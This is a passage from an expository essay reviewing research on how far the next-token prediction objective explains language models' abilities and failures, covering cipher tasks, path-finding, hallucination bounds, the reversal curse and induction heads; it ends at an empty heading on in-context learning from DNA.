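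The example also shows that "modelling the source" doesn't have to mean representing its phases explicitly. Any three consecutive symbols reveal the phase, and only six combinations of three can occur, so a table with six entries, each giving the right probability for the next symbol, would reach the minimum loss. Such a table wouldn't work for language, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and most long passages a model receives are new. A system of limited size has to treat many contexts alike, and to predict well it has to group contexts with similar continuations. The argument that prediction requires modelling depends heavily on this extra premise about limited size.

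The best predictor also doesn't need to learn everything about the underlying reality. The random bit could come from a coin or a radioactive atom without changing the probabilities of the symbols. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same sequence of symbols with the same probabilities, so even perfect prediction couldn't identify which one is at work. Sutskever's claim is therefore plausible for aspects of reality that affect what people write, but the argument doesn't extend to aspects that have no effect on the text.

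### Belief states in a trained network

Shai and colleagues tested whether Transformers trained only on next-token prediction contain such belief states, using two other small sources. One, called Mess3, has three hidden states and can emit three different symbols. Its belief states, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

For each input, the researchers recorded the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the input) and calculated the belief state an ideal observer would have. They then used linear regression to look for a weighted sum of the 64 activations that reproduced each probability in the belief state. The resulting points formed the predicted fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and a regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled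 the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed, so the regression had not imposed the shape on arbitrary data.

The second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95) but not distances between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had kept information about later tokens, although its training loss measured only its next-token predictions. This information was spread over several layers and was no longer fully present in the last one.

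This is good evidence that training can produce the distinctions that the theory calls for. It is weaker evidence about how the network uses them, because Shai and colleagues didn't test whether it updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. They also mention a Transformer that a researcher built by hand, which predicts the second source perfectly without representing its belief states in this linear form. So the objective alone didn't determine the form of the representation. The sources had at most five hidden states, whereas the belief states for natural language would have far more dimensions than a network has room for. A language model would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet specify what it would lose. (Experiments on larger systems, such as a model trained on Othello moves, look for internal representations more directly.)

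Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) derive a related result for text in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They assume that hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context and the next token. If a model's predictions match the true conditional distribution, and some further conditions hold, its internal representation is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the context. The proof assumes enough data, an expressive enough network and successful optimisation, so the result describes a model that has minimised its training loss. The proof also assumes that once the concepts are fixed, the context provides no further information about the next token, so the "concepts" would have to include grammar and exact wording as well as topic and sentiment.

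### What theorems say about next-token predictors

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that even a linear predictor, which scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the input, can perform complex computations by producing one token at a time. Such a predictor can't work out in one step whether exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1, but it can do so in two steps if it writes an intermediate token. It first writes c = 1 if a + b is at least 2, and c = 0 otherwise. It then answers 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Each step compares a weighted sum with a threshold, and the second step can use the result of the first because c is now part of the input.

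Malach generalises this by showing that a linear next-token predictor can efficiently learn to approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently, given suitable training texts. The texts have to spell out the intermediate steps, and their length grows no faster than some power of the computer's running time. Without these steps, learning can be extremely hard. For example, suppose the task is to determine whether an unknown subset of n bits contains an odd number of ones. If the training examples show only the final answers, methods based on gradient descent can need a number of updates that grows exponentially with n. If the examples also include a number of intermediate tokens proportional to log n, even a linear predictor can learn the task efficiently.

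Malach trained a fairly simple network, with 775 million weights and none of the attention layers that Transformers use, on four-digit multiplication with the working written out. It got 96.9% of 1,000 new problems exactly right, whereas GPT-4 had scored 5.3% in an earlier study. The comparison gives the small network an advantage, because it was trained only on multiplication.

The theorem shows that predicting tokens is a powerful enough procedure to produce difficult computations, but it doesn't show that a model can learn them from web text. Malach gets suitable training texts from a predictor that already simulates the target program and writes out every step, so the result depends largely on the data. People often publish an answer without their working, and the theorem doesn't cover a model trained on such text.

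A model's context window, the amount of preceding text it can use, also limits what even the best predictor can do. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) studies an artificial language generated by a hidden tree. Each branch of the tree has a colour different from its parent's, and the text consists of the colours in the bottom row. If the tree branches enough relative to the number of colours, a long text produced by the best predictor with a limited window is almost certainly one that no correctly coloured tree could have generated, even though each stretch is plausible on its own.

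Such a predictor can match the language faithfully only if its window grows in proportion to the length of the text. If it can also write notes to itself, it can reproduce the language exactly with a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the length. Gaitonde and colleagues found the same difference in Transformers they trained. The lowest loss a network can reach may therefore be well above the entropy of the text, and a predictor that reaches that minimum can lack abilities that a perfect one would have.

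Cao and Vempala prove a more encouraging result about networks that reach the minimum loss for their size. A test could take an opening and the next k tokens, and reject continuations that appear to come from the model rather than the real source. If it rejects 20% of the model's continuations but only 10% of the real ones, the model can be improved by making the rejected continuations less probable. They show that this lowers the loss by an amount that depends on how well the test works, and that a somewhat larger network can implement the change. So if the best somewhat larger network has almost the same loss, no such test can exist.

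In their theorem, the tests are recurrent networks of limited size and running time, and ε is the largest advantage any test may have in distinguishing the model's text from the source's. A developer, who doesn't need to know what the tests are, finds the network with the lowest loss at one size, then at a slightly larger size, and keeps the smaller network if the loss has fallen by less than ε²/4k. With a suitably random choice of the starting size, two attempts are enough at least 90% of the time. The network's size grows only as a power of k and 1/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the whole document. If the training text consists of correct derivations that a small network could check, the model will produce derivations that pass the same check almost as often.

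The proof concerns recurrent networks, not Transformers, and it assumes that the developer finds the lowest loss for each size, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. The model's running time in the proof can also grow exponentially with k, so the theorem can be consistent with the difficulty of factoring. Cao and Vempala give the example of a prompt asking for the prime factors of 49990139543. A small program can check the answer, but if factoring is as hard as most computer scientists believe, no model with a practical running time can factor large enough numbers.

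### A task that next-token training fails to teach

The theorems cover cases where either the training data is suitable or training successfully minimizes the loss. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a task in which the correct answer is easy to describe, but a model trained in the ordinary way doesn't learn to produce it.

The task is to find a path through a graph in which several separate paths start from the same centre. For example, two of the paths from a centre at node 7 might be 7, 12, 40, 3 and 7, 88, 5, 61. The input lists the connections in random order, then gives the start, 7, and the goal, 61. The model should output 7, 88, 5, 61. The easy way to solve this is to work backwards from the goal, finding that 5 leads to 61, 88 leads to 5, and 7 leads to 88.

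During training, however, the network is given the correct earlier part of the answer when it predicts each token. Once it has been given 88, it can predict 5 by finding the connection that starts at 88, without using the goal. It can predict every later node in the same way. Only the first choice, between 12 and 88, requires looking ahead. Once the network has learned the shortcut for the later nodes, they no longer help it learn that first choice. It then has to learn the entire backward search from a single token, with no training signal for getting part of the search right.

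Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small Transformer, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba (which has a different design) on 200,000 examples. The networks reproduced the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose the correct path about as often as random guessing would, half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers gave a network the wrong first node, it almost always followed that path to its end, which confirmed that it was using the shortcut.

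Reversing the answers largely solved the problem. A network that has to output 61, 5, 88, 7 needs only one simple lookup for each node, and even networks trained from scratch could learn this. In another version, the researchers hid the earlier part of the answer during training, so the network had to predict the entire path from the graph. Networks usually failed to learn this, but on some of the easier graphs they succeeded and also solved new graphs. These networks could therefore represent a solution that ordinary next-token training had failed to find.

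Reaching the minimum expected loss on this task requires looking ahead, because the true distribution gives the correct first node a probability of 1. But the networks minimised the loss on a finite set of examples, and they could do that by memorising the first node for each training graph. This doesn't contradict Malach's theorem, because the intermediate working in this task is the backward path, and the network has to output the first node before it has written any of that path. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but didn't test, that something similar happens with stories, whose writers often plan the ending before they write the beginning.

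The paper also distinguishes this failure from the more familiar worry that small errors build up as a model generates text. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, its chance of producing 200 tokens without a mistake is only about 13%. Such a model may still have learned the task, and a program that checks its output and backtracks could correct its mistakes, but no such program can fix a model that only guesses the first step.

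### Rare skills and the average loss

No real model reaches the theoretical minimum loss, and it is hard to tell from the average loss where a model falls short. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it would reduce the loss on those tokens by 2 nats, as happens when the probability of the right token rises from 0.1 to about 0.74. The average loss would fall by 0.000002 nats. If the average was 2 nats, doubling the number of weights would reduce it by about 0.1 nats according to Kaplan's scaling law, or 50,000 times as much.

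Sutskever's example of a detective novel is similar. If the novel has 100,000 tokens and five equally likely suspects, identifying the murderer reduces the loss on the murderer's name by log 5, or about 1.6 nats. Averaged over the novel, this is 0.000016 nats per token. A perfect predictor would have to pick up the clues, but a model could miss the solution to every detective novel and still have a very low average loss.

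The decomposition of loss into entropy and KL divergence shows how much we can infer about a particular skill from a model's average loss. Let δ be the amount by which the average loss exceeds the entropy, and let f be the share of tokens for which the skill matters. The KL divergence can't be negative in any context, so good predictions in one context can't cancel out errors in another. The average excess loss on the tokens that need the skill is therefore at most δ/f. If δ is 0.01 nats and the skill matters for half of all tokens, the excess on those tokens is at most 0.02 nats, so the model's predictions there must be close to optimal on average. If the skill matters for only one token in a million, the limit is 10,000 nats, which is too high to show whether the model has the skill.

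Cao and Vempala's theorem has the same limitation, because it averages a test's advantage over all positions in the text. A test that can catch an error at only one position in a million has an advantage of at most 0.000001. A guarantee with ε = 0.01 therefore allows the model to make that error every time. Reducing ε to 0.000001 would make the guarantee cover such errors, but it would multiply the theorem's bound on the network's size by 10¹⁶. The proof needs that bound, but a much smaller network might be enough.

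Pretraining can teach a skill that has little effect on the average loss. One token in a million is still 300,000 of the tokens on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, and each one helps adjust the weights. A rare skill can also use computations that the network has already learned for more common purposes. GPT-3 learned some addition, for example, even though addition matters for very few tokens. But a low average loss doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a particular rare skill.

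Someone could therefore infer from a very low loss that a model has mastered common patterns, such as subject-verb agreement, because it couldn't predict so well otherwise. To infer a rare ability, such as factoring, planning a path or solving a fictional murder, they would also need to know how often the ability helps, whether the training text shows the intermediate steps, and whether the network can learn a simpler shortcut. Measuring the loss only on tokens that require the ability would be more informative than averaging over all text, but that evidence would come from testing the model, not from the training objective.

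## Behaviour that the objective predicts correctly

A low average loss doesn't show whether a model has a particular rare ability, but knowing the objective may still help predict which of two similar tasks a model will do better. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues made such predictions about OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and tested them. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.) Their results are the best support so far for explaining a model's behaviour by its training objective.

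They call their method the teleological approach, from the Greek *telos* (goal), and illustrate it with birds. Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later. Its relative the scrub jay depends much less on stored seeds. Someone who knew only this could predict that nutcrackers have better spatial memory, and Balda and Kamil (1989) found that they do.

McCoy and colleagues apply this to a language model by asking what task it was trained on, what text it learned from and what kind of network it is. They answer that it is a neural network trained to predict the next word of Internet text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents this as an analysis at Marr's top level, which concerns the problem a system solves. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also went through post-training, but McCoy and colleagues left it out because pretraining makes up much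 more of the training.

### Deriving the predictions

The most surprising prediction concerns tasks with one right answer. In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". Anyone who can count through the alphabet can decode both equally well, regardless of which word is more common.

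A predictor looks for the output with the highest probability given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

Here P(input | output) measures how well a candidate answer fits the cipher text, and P(output) is how probable the candidate is as text on its own. Only one answer fits a given cipher text, so in theory P(output) makes no difference. But a network is unlikely to have learned the cipher perfectly. If it gives several candidates some chance of fitting, it will favour the more probable text.

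Suppose the cipher text stands for "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" A network might treat the last cipher word as 50 times more likely to stand for "owl" than for "own". If "own" is 1,000 times more probable at the end of that sentence, the combined odds favour "own" by 20 to 1. When McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on this sentence, it gave "own". They claim only that the network's behaviour should look roughly as if it calculated these two factors separately, not that it actually does so.

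They also predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in web text than on equally simple but rare tasks, because training provides more examples of the common ones. They expected the probability of the input to matter less than the probability of the answer. A rare input causes trouble only if the model needed experience with that particular input, whereas the probability of the answer matters whenever the model is unsure.

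### Ciphers, Pig Latin and scrambled sentences

McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer by starting with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones to get "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", then shuffled the words to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on the original and shuffled sentences, and on common and rare versions of the same task.

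| Task for GPT-4 (2023) | Probable or common case | Improbable or rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Ordinary sentence as answer: 51% | Shuffled words: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Ordinary sentence as answer: 97% | Shuffled words: 53% |
| Decode Pig Latin | Ordinary sentence as answer: 83% | Shuffled words: 28% |
| Encode in rot-13 | Ordinary sentence as input: 21% | Shuffled words: 11% |
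| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1: 82% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Encode in Pig Latin | Most common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |
| Join one letter from each word | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |

The cipher results are hard to explain by task difficulty. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, including 76% on a shift of 3, but below 3% on the other 22 shifts, including a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are also the most common in C4, a large collection of web text. People use a shift of 1 to explain the cipher, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and members of online forums use a shift of 13 (rot-13) to hide spoilers.

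Variants of Pig Latin allow a finer comparison because they differ in only one rule. In all of them, a speaker moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "times" becomes "imestay". The variants add different endings to words that begin with a vowel, so "in" becomes "inway", "inay", "inyay" or "inhay". McCoy and colleagues found 68 mentions of the "way" variant in the Pile, another large text collection, and only 8 of the "hay" variant. GPT-4 wrote Pig Latin more accurately in the more common variants. This difference largely disappeared when it translated Pig Latin back into English, probably because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

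If frequency causes these accuracy gaps, there should be no gap where the frequencies are similar. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in C4 as reverse alphabetical order, but people mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

The models' wrong answers also fit the theory. McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similar but unlikely one, then asked the models to decode the sentence from rot-13. At the changed word, both models gave the likelier word more often than the correct one. GPT-4, for example, decoded "otters" as "others" and "beige" as "big". It could hardly decode text with a shift of 10, and sometimes produced famous quotations instead. It decoded one sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be". This is what one would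 expect from Bayes' rule, because a model that has learned little about how the answer relates to the input has to rely more on what is probable in general.

People make some of the same mistakes as language models. McCoy and colleagues cite experiments in which participants took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. The researchers expect people to rely less on probability when decoding a cipher, but they didn't test this, so their results don't establish how far the behaviour is specific to language models.

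### Reasoning models and later tests

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1 (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems in writing before answering. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

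The effect of task frequency nearly vanished for o1. It scored 100% when joining first letters and 99.9% when joining second letters. But scores this close to 100% leave no room for a difference to show, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", and it sorted them noticeably better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On ciphers with improbable answers, it did better with a shift of 13 than 12.

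OpenAI hid o1's written reasoning but reported its length, which gave a second measure of difficulty. On all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, the model wrote more before giving improbable answers. It also wrote far more for the rare versions of the cipher and letter-joining tasks, though its accuracy was almost the same. On three other pairs of tasks, the length hardly differed.

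These results support the original theory, though less strongly than the 2023 experiments did, because McCoy and colleagues already had an explanation for either outcome. Training for reasoning might have removed the effect from o1, or the effect might have survived because o1 had probably also learned to predict text.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiments on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so it isn't known whether the effect persists in them. The more recent evidence is indirect. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on a cipher with a shift of 12. At best, GPT-4o got 36% of answers exactly right on natural text and 20% on random text. With a shift of 3, it decoded "udnler coptzh" as "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but GPT-4o turned the first, which should be "rakibo", into an English word.

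*CipherBank* (2025) found that all the models it examined, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, made many mistakes with names in two of its ciphers. This fits the theory because names are hard to guess from context, but names may also be difficult for other reasons. *Rashid* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to decipher text in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French and translate it into English. The model consistently guessed that the original language was English, even though it had been asked for an English translation. A preference for the most common language on the web would explain this, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation.

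Later models may get nearly everything right on tasks this short. Accuracy would then no longer reveal the effect, and researchers would need to use harder examples or count reasoning tokens, as they did with o1.

### A minimum rate of false statements

McCoy and colleagues predicted which tasks would be harder but not how often a model would fail. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a minimum rate of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. To illustrate hallucination, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

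Their argument turns the problem of producing true statements into a quiz. Take all plausible statements of some kind, and let V be the set of true ones and E the set of false ones. Assume that the training text contains only true statements. Half of the quiz consists of statements drawn from the training distribution, and the other half consists of falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can take the quiz if we count a statement as "accepted" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. If the model gets a share e of the quiz wrong, then

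rate of false statements ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ

The quantity δ measures calibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements with how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

A model that accepts a falsehood on the quiz gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so it will produce the falsehood at least that often. If it rejects a true statement, it gives too little probability to something in the training distribution. If δ is small, the missing probability must go to other rejected statements. The true statements among these can hold at most |V|/|E| in total, because each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|. When falsehoods greatly outnumber truths, nearly all of the missing probability therefore goes to falsehoods. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives the inequality, and the factor of 2 appears because each kind can occur in only half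 of the quiz.

The training objective favours a δ of zero, because if δ isn't zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted statements by some constant, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would lower the loss. A network flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore finish pretraining with δ close to zero. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

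Birthdays are the simplest application, because no pattern connects a person's name to a date and there are 364 wrong answers for every right one. A model can't work out a birthday that its training text doesn't mention. Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often such questions will come up. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species that appear there only once, the chance that the next butterfly is a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

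The exact theorem subtracts corrections from this figure. For N training examples and perfect calibration, they are 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. Together they come to about two percentage points with 100 million examples, which leaves a minimum of 18%, and about 12 points with one million, which leaves 8%. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%.

### Objections to the derivation

The objective alone doesn't imply that a model will make false statements. A model with the lowest possible expected loss would match the training distribution, so it would never state a falsehood if the training text were entirely true. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that such a model would need a prohibitive amount of data. The minimum error rate therefore comes from calibration combined with limited data.

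The birthday theorem also assumes that each fact is random and unrelated to all the others, but many facts follow patterns. A model may infer someone's probable nationality from a name, or a building's approximate age from its style, and so make fewer errors than the share of facts that appear once would suggest. The general inequality allows for such patterns, since they lower e, but e is hard to calculate for anything as varied as ordinary text. The framework also counts a trivial slip in a long biography and a completely invented life as one error each, a limitation that Kalai and colleagues mention.

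The bound applies only to well-calibrated models, which in practice mostly means base models. A program could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering only what it can find in a database or work out with a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The bound therefore doesn't explain why chatbots still make things up, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the way developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that is only 10% sure of an answer improves its expected score by guessing. They propose that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers, for example nine points when the model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident. Their explanation may be right, but it concerns incentives after pretraining, so it doesn't strengthen the case that the pretraining objective explains what models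 do.

The theorem's new claim is that the rate of hallucination depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data, which researchers can check. It didn't predict hallucination itself, which was also a familiar problem long before 2025. The general pattern, that models make more errors on rarer facts, looks right. Kalai and colleagues note that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, and in the 2023 experiments by McCoy and colleagues, the probability of the input mattered most when models had to give the birth dates of public figures.

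### The reversal curse

Kalai and colleagues say their argument would apply to any method of fitting a model to the distribution of text. They think producing one word at a time is no more significant for a language model than for a human speaker. The order of prediction does matter for another failure. Berglund and co-authors found in *The Reversal Curse* (2024) that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", and Kalai and colleagues list this among the causes that researchers have proposed for hallucination.

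The objective suggests why. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Daphne Marsh is the mayor of Thornley" and no other mention of her. Training rewards the network for giving a high probability to "the mayor of Thornley" after her name. It also scores the prediction of her name, but only from the words before it. No term in the loss measures whether the network would produce "Daphne Marsh" after "The mayor of Thornley is".

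This explains why the network doesn't have to learn the reverse, but not why it fails to. A network that stored the fact in a form usable in both directions would have the same loss on this sentence. To predict the failure, we must also assume that gradient descent tends to strengthen the link in the direction that training rewards without creating the reverse link. The explanation does suggest two remedies. A developer could add sentences that state the fact in the opposite order, or change the objective so that the network is trained to recover a hidden name from the rest of the sentence, which would reward the missing link directly.

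### Data, design and just-so stories

The reversal curse is unusual in depending on the direction of prediction. Most of the effects that McCoy and colleagues found depend on what the training text contains. GPT-4 did far better with a shift of 3, which people write about more, than with a shift of 2, although the objective was the same for both. A network trained to fill in missing words on the same web pages would also encounter few texts with a shift of 2 and few scrambled sentences, so it might well show the same pattern. McCoy and colleagues didn't train such a network, so their experiments don't pass the substitution test for next-token prediction in particular.

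A network's design can also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. In "She lost it and was completely out of", the last two words don't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half the sentences begin with "He" instead, the model will be wrong at least half the time, even though it has the same objective as a Transformer. The way a tokenizer splits words can cause errors too. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it receives as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

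So far the teleological approach has explained weaknesses better than strengths. Its predictions have the form "X is harder than Y", and McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models would make mistakes. They mention benefits, such as the practice in summarising that a model gets from predicting the text after "In summary", but they didn't test these, and they call it "remarkable" that a next-word predictor can decode rot-13 at all. Almost any account of learning from examples implies that a model will do worse where it has seen fewer examples, but predicting that it will learn a general procedure requires knowing much more about which solutions training tends to find.

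Biologists face a similar problem with teleological explanations, which explain a trait by its purpose. In a 1979 essay, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of assuming that every trait is an adaptation and of replacing each failed story about a trait's purpose with another. They compared some traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. The spandrels are a by-product of putting a dome on arches, although they hold mosaics and look designed for that purpose. McCoy and colleagues cite this essay, accept that teleological explanations can be incomplete or misleading, and conclude that researchers must test them.

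"Embers of Autoregression" attributes eleven effects to a model's origins, from social biases to trouble with tokenization, and a theory that can account for so many weaknesses risks ruling out very little. The paper also offers reasonable explanations for two unexpected results, but only after seeing them. The first came from a test in which GPT-4 had to replace each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard. The paper predicted that GPT-4 would struggle because it has never used a keyboard, and it scored 0%. Given a complete list of which letter replaces which, it should no longer have needed a keyboard, but it still scored only 12%. The paper suggests that the remaining errors might come from a general difficulty with manipulating symbols. The second result involved ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common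 in C4, a public collection of web text, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The paper suggests that GPT-4's training text might differ from C4, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

The counting experiments are less open to this objection, because a rival theory predicted a different result. If long lists are hard to count only because they are long, accuracy should depend on the size of the correct number, whereas if models favour probable answers, it should depend on how often people write that number. GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29. When it counted words, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the frequency of the correct number and 0.70 with the number's size. McCoy and colleagues then compared common numbers with rarer ones just above and below them, which kept the average size the same. The models were much more accurate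 on the common numbers.

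## Where the same objective gives different abilities

We can test how much the training objective explains by holding it fixed and changing everything else. The simplest comparison is between a Transformer and a table of word counts, known as an n-gram model. To build one, a programmer counts how often each token follows each short sequence in a large body of text. If "for i in" occurs 1,000 times and "range" comes next 700 of those times, the table gives "range" a probability of 0.7. No other table that uses the same number of preceding tokens has a lower loss on the training text. The table therefore has the same objective as GPT-3, but counting minimises the loss exactly, without gradient descent.

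In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie, Zhu and colleagues tested the base version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and it solved 34% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. A count table would solve practically none. A program that names a variable on its first line may need the name again on its thirtieth, and by then the name is no longer among the last four tokens the table's predictions are based on. Using more tokens doesn't help, because most long sequences in a new program won't have occurred in the training text, so the table has no counts for them.

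Someone who explains abilities by the objective can correctly reply that a count table is too crude to reach a low loss on new text, but this makes the network's design part of the explanation. In-context learning is the ability for which researchers have most closely studied what is needed besides the objective.

### A mechanism that needs two layers

Transformers move information between tokens through attention heads. At each position, a head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that continues repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the pair raises the probability that B comes next.

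Suppose a story mentions a Mrs Quillfeather, and the tokenizer splits her name into "Quill" and "feather". When "Quill" appears for the second time, the pair works like this:

1. A head in an early layer has already copied information about each token into the position after it. The position of the first "feather" therefore contains a record that "Quill" came just before.
2. At the second "Quill", a head in a later layer compares the current token with these records. The best match is at the first "feather", so that position gets most of the weight.
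3. The later head copies "feather" from that position towards the output, which makes "feather" more probable as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues call the later head an induction head. It works for almost any A and B and, unlike a count table, doesn't store which tokens usually follow which. The researchers identify induction heads by testing heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. The same mechanism can make some predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and a model became worse at predicting "Potter" there once it had induction heads.

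A standard Transformer with only one attention layer can't do this. A head assigns its weights by comparing the current token with each earlier token, so it can't use what came before an earlier token unless a previous layer has recorded it.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th, where it has much more text to use. In models with at least two layers, the difference stayed below 0.15 nats until they had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during the same short period, which comes 1 or 2% of the way through a large model's training. The one-layer model had the same objective and training text, but it never formed induction heads and acquired little in-context learning.

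Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so the researchers also intervened. They altered the network so that when a head compared the current token with an earlier one, the comparison also included the token just before the earlier one. This lets one layer do what normally takes two. One-layer models with this alteration acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner than usual. The researchers also removed individual heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

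*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar jump in a small labelling task. At first, the network picked at random between the two labels in its prompt. Its accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in its second layer. Cutting the direct connection between the first layer's heads and the output reduced accuracy by only 0.01 points, so the first-layer heads weren't producing the answers.

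The evidence for large models is weaker, because Olsson and colleagues didn't run the removal experiments on them. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found induction heads that also match tokens by meaning. One of these heads, given a sentence in English and then in French, attends to the English words that correspond to the next part of the French. But a few examples can't show that such heads account for most of what a large model learns from its prompt. The measure of in-context learning is also very broad. It was about 0.4 nats for both small and large models, whereas GPT-3's ability to benefit from worked examples depended heavily on its size.

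### Which training data produces the ability

A Transformer with enough layers still needs suitable data. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) kept the network and the objective the same and changed the training examples. They used images of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by a numerical label, then a ninth whose label the network had to predict. In the standard version, a character kept the same label throughout training.

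In some sequences, called "bursty", the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight. The network could find the label by remembering it from earlier in training or by copying it from the current sequence. Both methods give the right answer, so a network that used either one perfectly would have the same loss on these sequences.

To find out which method a network had learned, the researchers showed it two new characters, with four examples of each, and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random. Memorised labels don't help in this test, and guessing between the two labels gives 50% accuracy. Networks succeeded only if their training data was bursty and included many different characters, each of them rare. They did better as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and better still with 12,800, which the researchers produced by rotating and flipping the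 images. Varying a character's label between sequences also helped, as did using several people's handwriting for the same character. These changes seem to work by making labels harder to memorise without making them much harder to copy.

In most of these experiments, networks that were good at copying labels were bad at remembering them. Networks could do both when the frequencies of the characters followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. They memorised the common characters and relied on the current sequence for the rest. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this law, although Chan and colleagues warn that the best distribution may depend on how the network is trained.

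In the same study, recurrent networks with the same number of layers and weights as the Transformer did no better than chance on the new characters. But later researchers have found in-context learning in networks of other designs, so it isn't unique to Transformers.

The loss in these experiments depended only on the label of the ninth image, so the results don't transfer directly to models that predict every token of a text. But language has the properties that mattered. For example, a surname that is very rare on the web may appear twenty times in one article, where copying it from an earlier mention is a good way to predict it.

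### In-context learning from DNA

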